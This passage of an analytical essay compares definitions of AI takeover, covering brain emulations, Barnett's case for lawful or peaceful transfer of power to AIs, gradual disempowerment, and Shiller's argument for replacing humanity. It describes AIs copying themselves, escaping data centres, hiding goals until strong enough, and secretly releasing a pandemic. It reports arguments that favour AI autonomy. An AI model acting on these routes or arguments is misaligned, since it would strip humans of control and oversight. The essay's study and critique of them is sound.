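| 100% | 0% | 0% | Takeover | Takeover |

Carlsmith's verdict depends on descent from humans in the rows where emulations hold 55 or 99 per cent of the power. In both, digital minds, including emulations, hold at least 95 per cent, so anyone who counted emulations as AIs would have to call both outcomes takeovers.

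Whether 10 per cent is appreciable depends partly on what is being divided. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so a tenth of them would give the emulations at least ten billion. A tenth of political power could be worth almost nothing, as a party with a tenth of the seats in a parliament may lose every vote. It would also matter whether the emulations could keep their share. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith briefly considers humans who end up sharing power with misaligned AIs that they can't defeat. He calls this situation dire and doubts that it would be stable, because AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to take more. If AIs won a 90/10 split by force, the takeover might therefore still be under way.

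Carlsmith's writings are not fully consistent on this example. In the notes that Barnett was commenting on, Carlsmith discusses AIs that take over with the help of some humans. If those humans end up with a "meaningful share" of the power to steer the future and can still pursue roughly the values they had before, he says this is not a full AI takeover, though it may be quite bad on other grounds. So if the emulations in the example had joined the AIs' side in exchange for their 10 per cent, and that share was meaningful, the notes would support Greenblatt's verdict, but the definition in Carlsmith's reply would not.

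### Wider definitions of humanity's heirs

Neither definition mentions genetically engineered people. If engineered successors ran the world, no AIs would be in power, so there would have been no AI takeover, however strange the successors were. They could still be dangerous, though. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith compares creating agents much more intelligent than humans to playing with fire, and says that the same caution would apply to new biological agents, "human or non-human". His reason for worrying about AI therefore also applies to agents that his definition of takeover excludes.

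Carlsmith's argument in the 2021 report also has separate premises, among its six, for the claim that AIs will permanently disempower nearly all humans and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely follows Ord's definition of "catastrophe." Someone could accept Ord's broad definition of humanity, agree that AIs will disempower every human being, and still deny that the result would be a catastrophe, if the AIs were moral agents who made good use of the future. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would reliably give AIs good aims.

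Holden Karnofsky describes the most inclusive category, "digital people", in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, though he does not define takeover. His standard example is an upload, but he also includes digital beings that don't derive from human brains and may not resemble present-day humans at all, as long as they have moral value and human rights and are at least as capable as people are now. He describes such beings as "descendants" of humanity in a broad sense. An AI that engineers designed from scratch could therefore be a digital person for Karnofsky, but Carlsmith would count it towards the AIs' share.

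Surveys are usually less specific. In 2023, for example, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of "the human species". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether an emulation belongs to the species, so two researchers who both expected emulations to become the majority could have given very different probabilities.

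### Why descent might matter

The best argument for the descent test is that emulations would start with human values. Scanning a person's brain copies their loves, habits and scruples, even if nobody understands how the brain stores them. AI developers who use machine learning have no comparable guarantee. As Carlsmith explained in 2021, they search for systems that perform well by some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems acquire. A system may behave well in training and still have objectives that no human has ever had.

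In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith suggests why this might matter so much to people who worry about AI. Everyone dies and leaves the future to others, usually without despair. He thinks this is because people broadly trust human civilisation to keep arguing, learning and correcting its mistakes until its values are good enough. They don't demand that their great-grandchildren agree with them. The fear is that an AI takeover would end this process. If emulations can continue it, a future they control resembles an ordinary case of one generation succeeding another.

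But Carlsmith questions how much this proves. He mentions Robin Hanson's charge that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. Anyone who can tolerate distant human descendants having very different values from their own needs to explain why they couldn't tolerate similar differences in an AI. A defender can answer that human descendants share a starting point with us, while an AI's goals might be random by comparison. That depends on what AIs turn out to be like. A carefully trained AI might well have better values than the worst humans, who could also become emulations.

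A different reason is that a person might remain the same person after becoming digital. Karnofsky imagines a surgeon replacing his neurons, one at a time, with electronic devices that pass on exactly the same signals. His behaviour would never change, and he argues that he would never notice anything fading, even though his brain would end up made of hardware. If he is right, a person can survive the move to a computer, and it would make little sense to say that an AI had taken power from someone who still had it. Karnofsky is less sure that a separate digital copy of him would be him. He answers "sort of" and says his argument doesn't depend on whether it would.

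Consent also supports this view, since people who choose to be uploaded have agreed to what they become, while an AI built from scratch could not have been asked beforehand. But the volunteers can consent only for themselves. If a thousand people become uploads and their copies later outnumber everyone else, the people who were not uploaded will not have agreed to become a minority.

Carlsmith himself raises the most awkward objection, in a comment on a related problem. Yudkowsky once proposed that a powerful AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Its programmers would have to choose whose wishes to include, and most people think they ought to include everybody's, not just their own. Carlsmith argues that, unless we simply favour our own species, the main arguments for including all of humanity apply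 equally to AIs that already share the world with us.

He was discussing whose wishes to count, not the definition of takeover, but his point still challenges anyone who thinks that descent justifies power. Suppose an emulation and an AI have lived side by side for years, are equally intelligent and treat their neighbours equally well. The descent test would count a transfer of power to the emulation as a human affair and a transfer to the AI as part of a takeover. The test is a coherent way to sort outcomes, but it needs further support as a claim about who deserves power, since ancestry alone has rarely seemed a good reason to give power to some humans rather than others.

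### Hanson's emulation economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson used standard economics to work out in detail what a world of brain emulations, or "ems", might look like. He assumed that brain emulation arrives before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs. Ems can copy themselves in moments, so competition drives their wages down to roughly the cost of the computers that run them. Employers want the most productive workers, so most ems are copies of a few hundred or a thousand exceptional people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so.

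Biological humans can't compete for work in this economy, so they retire and live on whatever they own. At the start they own nearly everything, and because the economy grows quickly, even modest investments can make them rich. But people without savings, insurance or charity could starve. Humans also become spectators, since an em can live through years in a few days of human time. Hanson thought ems might respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to protect themselves from each other. This protection would last only as long as those laws did, and he expected the em era to end within perhaps a year or two of human time.

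On the descent test, this story is an example of emulation majority and involves no AI takeover, because power passes from some human minds to others. A defender of the biology test would say that humanity had lost control of the world almost overnight. Someone poor and unemployed who had never heard of either test might reasonably agree, since it would make little difference to them that the new rulers remembered being born to humans.

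Hanson's prediction also weakens the argument from inherited values. If ems come from a thousand people chosen for productivity, they inherit the values of those people rather than those of humanity in general. They may be unusually driven, or unusually willing to let their employers delete their copies. All of them would still pass the descent test. A defender could require that the rulers descend from a broad range of people, but neither Carlsmith nor Greenblatt does.

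Karnofsky took much of his inspiration from Hanson's book, although he found it too specific and didn't expect the real future to look much like it. He sketches a gentler transition in which a few tens of thousands of people make digital copies of themselves. The law gives the copies full rights. Nobody may create a digital person without paying in advance for a long period of running time, and server owners can't significantly change a digital person's surroundings without that person's consent. Digital people work, marry, have digital children and answer emails from the people they were copied from.

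Karnofsky deliberately tilts this story towards the optimistic side, but biological humans still end up on the margins. He expects digital people to become the dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed, and thinks they would probably decide what life is like for everyone else. If relations stay friendly, biological humans might get medicine that cures ageing. If the law let server owners run whatever they liked, people could copy others and force the copies to work or submit to experiments.

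He also warns that a digital society might become permanent. Its members need not age or die, and the designers of its virtual world could program it to reset to an earlier state whenever a party or religion they opposed gained ground. He notes that the same technique could protect human rights forever, but finds the prospect disturbing. A permanent free society and a permanent dictatorship would both pass the descent test, because minds descended from humans would run both.

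### A tyranny that is not an AI takeover

Emulation coup, in which a few emulations seize power by force, is the hardest case for this position. No AI without human ancestry holds any power, so by Carlsmith's definition the outcome isn't a takeover and therefore can't be a *bad* takeover. Greenblatt's definition gives the same result, because digital post-humans hold nearly all the power.

Yet the emulations could use many of the methods people fear from AIs. In 2021 Carlsmith listed ways an AI might gain power, including breaking into computers, acquiring more hardware to run extra copies of itself, and coordinating those copies better than any group of humans could. An emulated general could do all of this. A million copies of one ambitious person would at first share the same memories and goal, which would remove one of the main obstacles to an ordinary coup, finding accomplices the leader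 can trust. An emulation that inherited human values would also inherit human ambition, and Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that the history of atrocities by intelligent, strategic humans is not comforting.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that much of this kind of danger depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, because anyone who wants more copies has to pay for them. But if processors are easy to steal, whoever breaks into the most machines can quickly run the most minds, and emulation could destabilise relations between countries.

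Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. The first emulations would then be slow and expensive to run, and society would have time to adapt. If scientists achieved emulation only after computing had become very cheap, vast numbers of fast emulations could appear almost at once. They also tentatively favoured open research, but only if people could secure the computers involved. These conclusions are about making emulation less dangerous, so they would make little sense to someone who thought human descent guaranteed a safe outcome.

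Carlsmith and Greenblatt fairly reply that "AI takeover" was never meant to cover every disaster. A human dictator with an ordinary army is terrible too, and nobody calls that an AI takeover. Keeping the terms separate can be useful, since preventing a misaligned AI from escaping is different work from preventing a general from copying himself. But "no AI takeover" can sound like good news when it isn't, because a forecaster could correctly give AI takeover a very low probability and still expect most people to live under a digital tyrant.

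### How close brain emulation is

Emulations can affect the verdict only if they exist and hold some power when AIs become powerful enough to take over. None exist now. Scientists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

Progress has been much faster recently. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a computer model of the brain out of highly simplified neurons. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond to start feeding. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a model of this kind steering a simulated fly body. A model that gets some reflexes right is still far from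 a copy of a particular fly, including whatever that fly had learned.

Mammal brains are much harder to emulate. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing around 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume, with roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections, according to Carlsmith's 2021 report. Even a perfect wiring map wouldn't be enough, because an emulation would also need to capture how strong each connection is, how the brain's chemistry affects it and how it changes with experience.

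Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Karnofsky relied on an estimate that about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would match a human brain, and noted that in 2021 a computer costing around $10,000 could do a tenth of that. The same source's high estimate was ten million times larger, and a computer that powerful would have cost about $1 trillion. He thought neuroscience would be the hard part, and wrote that researchers didn't seem anywhere near understanding the brain well enough.

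Karnofsky nevertheless thought digital people might appear within decades, because advanced AI could greatly speed up the science. If so, powerful AIs will come before emulations, and misaligned AIs that seized power early would face only biological opponents. The exception for emulations would then make no difference to whether a takeover had happened. It would matter if humans kept control of their AIs long enough to develop emulation with them. But Carlsmith warns that relying on emulation instead of superintelligent AI agents might be slower or more expensive.

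## The view that a lawful, voluntary transfer of power is acceptable

Greenblatt's definition excludes AIs that gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their promises. Matthew Barnett goes further and thinks such a transfer would probably be good, or at worst neutral, even if the AIs have no human ancestry and humans end up with very little influence. He cares most about how the AIs got their power, which is the process test.

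In a 2023 comment, Barnett called the term "AI takeover" ambiguous. He wrote that it makes people imagine a violent revolution, but taken literally it also covers AIs that win legal rights and that people then hire to run society "fair and square". He thought such a peaceful takeover would be good. He quoted the comment in 2025 after Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, attacked his views in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong. In his reply, Barnett distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, in which humans willingly hand it over through legal and economic processes.

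Barnett (2025) had already defined peaceful disempowerment more fully in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. In his definition, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but there is no major violence or catastrophe, and humans and AIs continue to share power in a way that benefits both. He would not call it peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until humans died, stole all human wealth and left people very poor, or subverted the legal system until humans had no rights. Heating the atmosphere need not be illegal or involve a fight, so this definition covers results as well as methods, while Barnett's shorter statements mention only methods.

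### Why AIs might obey the law

Barnett's case depends partly on a forecast he made in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He wrote that probably no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, then get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compared them to genetically engineered people, who might become cleverer and more persuasive than everyone else without wanting to overthrow the state.

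In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett explained why early AI agents might seek power lawfully. He expects them to appear before any AI can conquer the world, while the people in charge of them can still modify them or switch them off. Such an AI could try to escape from its data centre or ask for the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI with some of these rights can pursue its goals openly and has something to lose by committing crimes, while an AI that is refused all of them has a reason to hide its goals and wait.

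Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, theft would be a poor strategy, because it could not make paperclips in prison or once switched off. It would make more through honest business, provided it could legally own a factory and trade. Barnett adds that if AIs turned out to share human goals, humans would lose little by granting them legal rights, since the AIs could give their earnings away.

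Barnett cites work by Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, and Salib takes a similar view. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Salib said that current law, which treats AI systems as the property of their owners or makers, probably makes a catastrophe more likely. He thought giving sufficiently capable AIs a small set of private-law rights might reduce the danger.

Barnett also thinks self-interest would protect human property. AIs would want their own property to be secure from other AIs, and if they can earn far more than humans, they have little reason to weaken property rights to take what humans own. Even an easy takeover might leave an AI worse off than growing rich lawfully.

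The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Barnett was only moving the line between what AIs may and may not do. He argued that wherever the line is, an AI that wants something it is not allowed to have will look for ways to get it secretly or to change the rules. He compared the proposal to giving burglars the money so they don't have to pick the locks. Barnett answered that people with very different aims mostly live together in peace, and cited the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational opponents as failures of bargaining.

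Byrnes then imagined an AI whose human partners in a contract are managing their part badly. It could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died, so it secretly releases a pandemic, accepting a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. On Fearon's account, the two sides should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to the pandemic, but here the bargain is that humans pay the AI not to release it, which is extortion. Byrnes also thinks most people follow the rules because they strongly want to fit in with others, and he sees no reason to expect the same of AIs.

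Barnett's argument is strongest for AIs that courts and police can still punish, and the paperclip-maker in his example is no more capable than a human. A much more capable AI would have less to fear from human police and less to gain from trading with human workers. Its restraint would then depend on other AIs enforcing the law.

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Barnett's essay, asked how AIs with their own goals would get rich. He argued that humans start out with all the wealth, and that most would rather use obedient AIs than pay independent ones. Copying an AI is cheap, so competition would also push its wages down to what it costs to run. Barnett replied that AIs with independent goals could arise in several ways, such as through errors in training or changes in the people and organisations they were built to serve. If Finnveden is right about wages, however, AIs would probably acquire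 most of the world's wealth through gifts and through managing human property, so it would matter a great deal whether the owners understood what they were giving away.

### What humans would keep

Barnett doesn't expect people to become poor, even if AIs come to own most things. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The aristocrats lost their dominance within a century or two, but many of them stayed rich, because industry created most of the new wealth rather than taking it from them. Some invested in factories and did better than before.

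Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge for the opposite lesson, that owning capital did not keep the aristocrats in power once the economy around them grew quickly. Both lessons fit the history. But the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were also people and needed food, clean air and somewhere to live. AIs with alien aims might need none of these, so the analogy is better evidence that humans would lose power than that they would remain comfortable.

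### Barnett's change of view

Barnett sounds much less relaxed in a 2023 account of how AI could lead to disaster. In it, AI improves gradually, and within one to ten years AI and advanced robots go from producing 10 per cent of economic output to nearly all of it. Humans retire and cede control while keeping their official titles. Almost all the AIs are fine with working for people at first, but their values drift and they eventually decide to stop obeying, leaving humans disempowered or extinct.

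He called this scenario somewhat likely and "very bad", and said it could happen without deception and even with near-perfect alignment. He put its probability at no more than 50 per cent, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the problem and suggest ways to prevent it. In the discussion that followed, he said it would count as disempowerment if humans controlled a tiny fraction of the universe and survived only because a few AIs preserved them like an endangered species. That outcome worried him much less than extinction, but he still didn't want it for humanity.

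By 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. The company published an essay arguing that the automation of all jobs is inevitable and that speeding it up would be desirable. Kulveit called this extreme technological determinism and accused the founders of inventing clever reasons to see themselves as heroes while doing evil. He contrasted the essay with the 2023 account, saying that Barnett had once called an outcome very bad, with no sure remedy, but now seemed to consider it inevitable, good and worth hastening. Kulveit found it especially telling that the essay left out the reasons Barnett had given in 2023 why people might be able to avoid the outcome.

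Another participant in the thread doubted that the company was the reason for the change, because its founders seemed to have held similar views long before they started it. Barnett agreed that his views had changed but said that Kulveit inferred too much from one comment. He said that the 2023 scenario was still his best guess about how AI could go wrong, and that his mistake had been to write "disempowerment" without distinguishing violent from peaceful disempowerment. He wanted faster progress because he expected it to lead to medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He thought violent takeover was unlikely, doubted that a pause would make it much less likely, and considered the remaining risk worth taking.

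This defence is only partly convincing. Barnett had praised peaceful takeover in 2023, so he did not invent the distinction to suit his company. But the scenario he called very bad that year contains hardly any violence. People cede control voluntarily, and the AIs later stop obeying them. It counts as violent disempowerment only if the AIs use force at the end, which the account doesn't specify.

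Barnett's reply also doesn't address the charge about inevitability. This matters for his own standard, because a transfer that nobody can prevent is hard to call voluntary. Other commenters disputed the inevitability. One pointed out that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War, and another that China kept silk-making largely to itself for centuries.

### Starvation without a crime

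A commenter in the same thread asked Barnett about AIs that break no laws but leave large numbers of people unable to provide for themselves, for example by buying up farmland and using it for something other than food. Barnett said it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, and just as bad if other humans caused it. But he didn't think giving AIs legal rights would lead to this, because automation would create enough wealth to meet everyone's material needs easily. He expected biological humans to live on dividends, interest, asset sales, welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs such as childcare where customers prefer to hire a person.

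General abundance doesn't guarantee cheap food, because people can't manufacture land as they can software. Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on the land and energy used to produce its food. If its income rises tenfold while demand from AIs makes land and energy a hundred times more expensive, food will take all of its new income. A family that owned a farm could sell it and become very rich, so the danger is mainly to people who own nothing. Barnett could reply that the government should pay those people a benefit that rises with the price of food. A society that rich could presumably afford the benefit, but someone would have to force it to pay.

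The commenter had the same worry. If more than nine in ten people needed welfare or charity to survive, they would have lost the bargaining power that comes from doing necessary work, and the commenter didn't trust today's political institutions to look after them. Jobs where customers prefer humans would be too few to make a difference. A second critic described AIs that fairly outcompete nearly all human businesses and end up owning everything, including the rights to all water, partly because nobody cared enough to guarantee humans a minimum.

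Barnett had faced similar objections in 2024, in the comments on a post by Carlsmith about when an AI would find it rational to seek power. One reader offered two deliberately extreme cases. In one, AIs create an ideology so infectious that people worship the AIs and voluntarily starve to feed the growing robot economy. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating, fusion-powered factories. The oceans boil, and everyone dies except the people who took the bribes.

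Barnett said he would call the second case both violent and unlawful, unless bribery were widely recognised as legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. As for the ideology, he thought it was very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative scenarios, and he preferred to be clear about which type of takeover worried him most. The reader then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying, and pointed out that people don't usually call it violence when coal companies' pollution melts the ice caps and causes floods.

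With that amendment, the ocean case is a counterexample to any test based only on crimes and force. Barnett's 2025 definition avoids the problem by excluding a fatally heated atmosphere, but the answer then depends on what happened to people, regardless of whether the AIs broke the law.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require an environmental catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. People control these systems partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so keeping them running means keeping people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

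In the economy, the dependence works through wages. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms pay people because they need them, and people spend the money on what they want, so other firms produce it. If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and what humans want has less effect on what firms make. This can happen even if managers don't intend it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to a rival whose AIs decide faster. People also have less reason to train for a job that a machine will soon do.

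The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich by present standards while their share of economic power shrinks. They consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. The disempowerment could also become absolute, as in the farmland case, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

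Culture has also depended on humans to pass on ideas and customs. A belief that ruined the communities that held it would usually disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AIs write, recommend and consume much of the world's culture, an ideology hostile to humans could spread without human believers. AI companions might also replace friends, advisers and therapists because they are endlessly patient.

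A chatbot personality called Sydney is a small example of an idea that spreads easily among machines. Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed this emotionally volatile personality in 2023, calling itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the text companies use to train later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney, though the actual harm has been small.

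States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and courts, and serve as police and soldiers. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push rulers towards more responsive government. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also use AI to predict and suppress protests, without relying on human soldiers who might refuse orders.

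One participant in the LessWrong thread thought that the loss of human soldiers would be decisive. The commenter argued that for most of history the powerful needed the labour of the masses and treated them badly anyway. Treatment improved only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and AI weapons would remove that reason to treat people better. Kulveit doubted that force was so special, since a government with enough money can hire mercenaries. He added that modern armies could already suppress much larger unrest than they do, and that economic power and culture help to restrain them.

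The three systems normally restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one to repair another can shift the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more control over what they read and believe. If voters gain more direct power over the state, whoever shapes culture can influence the state through them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to lobby governments and sway public opinion.

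David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Duvenaud regards liberal democracy as an aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

The paper gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't show that the outcome is this likely. The comparison with oil states gives mixed evidence. Norway is still a democracy after decades of large oil revenues, although it was one before it found the oil. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens little political voice but a high standard of living. That fits Barnett's expectation that people can lose influence and stay comfortable, though the rulers in those countries are human.

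### What Barnett's side can answer

Someone watching only for lawbreaking could find nothing to object to in this whole process. Firms may legally replace workers, and governments may legally cut benefits. The law could also change along the way. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to play a growing part in drafting and interpreting legislation, possibly until people can't follow the law without AI help. AIs with that much influence could make their own conduct legal.

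Barnett can answer that he wants a carefully chosen set of freedoms and limits that serves the welfare of both humans and AIs, not acceptance of whatever the law allows. He favours granting AIs freedoms gradually because their behaviour is hard to predict. Under his proposal, a legislature could still protect farmland or guarantee everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, including heavier taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own, but they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. Countries that adopted them could fall behind countries that didn't.

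The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people could still enforce a guarantee once nobody needed their work, taxes or military service, and less about whether mass starvation would be acceptable. Barnett expects great wealth to make the guarantee cheap. His critics reply that even a cheap guarantee would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power.

The two sides disagree more deeply about relative disempowerment, which Barnett doesn't think is bad in itself. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, he imagined silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. He would find it strange to worry if they lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth, and he asked anyone who fears other AIs to name the morally relevant difference between those AIs and these robots. Another commenter answered that humans have a special responsibility because they create the AIs. By analogy,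 the commenter argued, if an oracle told us that a group of babies would grow up to be extremely influential, we ought to take more care than usual over their upbringing.

### Peaceful, legal and voluntary

In his reply to Kulveit, Barnett used "peaceful" and "voluntary" interchangeably for one kind of transfer, which he said happens through legal processes. These are three separate conditions. A transfer is peaceful if nobody uses or threatens force, legal if nobody breaks the laws in effect at the time, and voluntary if the people who lose power freely agree to give it up.

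Lawful AI majority requires only that the transfer be legal, whether or not anyone uses force or people agree to it. The first three stories below are versions of it. In the last two, the AIs end up with the same share of power, but someone breaks the law.

| How AIs gain most of the power | Non-violent? | Legal? | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed owners give AIs their companies, and nearly all voters choose AI candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
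| Each company hands control to AIs because its rivals have, though nearly every owner wishes that none of them had | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| AIs buy most of the land, and police remove the tenants who refuse to leave | No | Yes | No |
| AIs secretly alter election results | Yes | No | No |
| With nearly everyone's support, a president gives AIs powers that the constitution reserves for humans | Yes | No | Yes |

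The evictions are a problem for anyone who defends a transfer of power because it is nonviolent. Every system of property ultimately depends on force, and Barnett presumably doesn't object when the police remove a trespasser. So he must mean illegitimate force when he says "violence". If force is legitimate whenever the law permits it, lawful evictions by AI landlords are acceptable however many people they make homeless. Otherwise, Barnett needs a standard of fairness beyond the law.

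The companies that copy their rivals are closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Every owner signs a valid contract, and nobody threatens them with violence. But each owner must either adopt AI or go out of business, and none of them can make every company hold back. Their employees and customers have even less choice. Barnett could call the transfer voluntary because each contract was, or admit that it wasn't voluntary and defend it by its results.

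Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment depends on people handing over power willingly, but AIs could lawfully gain a majority without most people ever having agreed to it. A vote would give people a more direct say, though a majority that voted to hand power to AIs would also be deciding for the minority and for people not yet born. It is hard to say what would make consent valid in that case.

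## The view that the successors' values and experiences decide

People who rely on the value test care more about whether the successors have lives worth living and aims worth pursuing than about how they gained power. An AI with no human ancestry can therefore pass the test, and an emulated tyrant fails it even though the descent test would count that tyrant's rule as human.

A successor can have good experiences without good values, or good values without any experiences. Blissful AIs might fill the galaxy with paperclips, which could still be a good outcome for someone who counts only experiences. Machines that felt nothing might protect rainforests and complete unfinished proofs, but nobody would be left to enjoy the results. Writers who hold versions of this view differ a good deal in whether they stress values or experiences.

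### Definitions that depend on values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined AI takeover partly by the AIs' values. In 2023 he described it as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people weren't able to build AIs that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. Under this definition, AIs that govern the world but care a lot about helping humans have not taken over.

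Because of the "or", AIs can avoid the label by meeting either condition. The AIs in the chosen ending avoid it because they share human values, even though no humans remain for them to help. In a lawful AI majority, the AIs have alien aims, so Christiano would call it a takeover unless they also cared a lot about helping people. This is nearly the reverse of Barnett's approach, because the classification depends on the AIs' values rather than on whether they obey the law. Christiano doesn't mention emulations, but most of them would presumably share human values and so avoid the label.

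He also said that a takeover need not kill anyone and "may not even be an objectively terrible future", though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. His definition therefore compares the AIs' values with ours rather than with an objective standard of goodness, so rule by AIs that had better values than ours but cared little about us would still be a takeover.

Nick Bostrom applied a more impartial standard to a larger category. In 2013 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Posthumans and any AI that people built would both originate from Earth. A paperclip-making AI that killed everybody would arguably be Earth-originating intelligent life, so intelligent life would not have gone extinct. The outcome would still be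 an existential catastrophe, because the AI would have destroyed the potential for anything desirable. Whether a outcome counts as a catastrophe under this definition therefore depends mostly on what "desirable" means, which Bostrom left open, partly because he thought people don't yet know which outcomes are best.

Anyone who hopes for a very long future has a practical reason to accept a definition of this kind. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that trillions of years lie ahead of us. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* objects to the word "us", because bodies that need oxygen, water and food will never reach other galaxies. If that is right, only other kinds of beings could live through most of the future Ord describes.

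### Shiller's argument for replacement

Saying that humans should make room for their successors goes much further than accepting that successors could inherit the future. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended the stronger claim in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*. He argued that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

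Shiller begins by assuming that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way, so that these minds can fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that designers could leave out human failings comparatively easily. Evolution selected traits that helped our ancestors survive but did not always make them happy, and people still age, crave what harms them and treat each other cruelly.

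He then adds a moral principle he calls Future Beneficence. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by appealing to a principle most people already accept, that it is wrong to gain a little now by greatly harming future generations. On this principle, burning fossil fuels for profit is wrong even though the people who suffer from the warming would not have been born under a different energy policy. If no particular person would have been better off, Shiller argues, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. It is then hard to see why there should be a duty to avoid the worse future but no reason to choose the better one. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the far future, so almost all of them would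 be forbidden if benefits could never balance harms.

Shiller's final premise is that the finite supply of land, energy and raw materials could support much better lives if artificial creatures used it instead of humans. Shiller concludes that the next generation should be artificial.

Shiller rejects force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. Instead, people could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to take part, and says people may keep a right to have natural children. He writes that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". This is close to the chosen ending, except for the reason behind it.

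He responds to several arguments for keeping humans. One is that a life without obstacles might be shallow. He replies that designers could give their creations whatever obstacles made life best, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the human mixture of cancer, rashness and short lives were already ideal. Another is that medicine might perfect humans, but he expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing a body that wasn't designed for repair. A third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a small number of human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

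This last reply weakens his case for extinction. If a few human communities would use so few resources that the successors could keep them, there would be no need to end the human race. Extinction looks even less necessary if, as Greenblatt estimates, preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources of an AI that controlled space. Shiller's argument depends on the successors and the humans competing for the same planet, and it would be strongest if nobody could ever leave it.

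The principle also applies only if people lose little by being replaced, and they can lose more than physical comfort. Many people would find their work and projects less meaningful if they knew that nobody would come after them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues for creating such offspring partly on these grounds. He suggests that human-like lives continuing after our deaths help to give meaning to ours, and that artificial offspring could provide them. But someone could act on this reason for having artificial descendants while also having children.

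AI safety researchers would first dispute the assumption about human failings, since developers can't yet write a character into a machine, as Shiller imagines, and confirm that it is there. He accepts that sceptics may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests they could doubt that machines can be conscious, that human value is replaceable, or that we have duties to the future, but he doesn't suggest doubting that designers will be able to control what they make.

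### Worthy successors and inevitable ones

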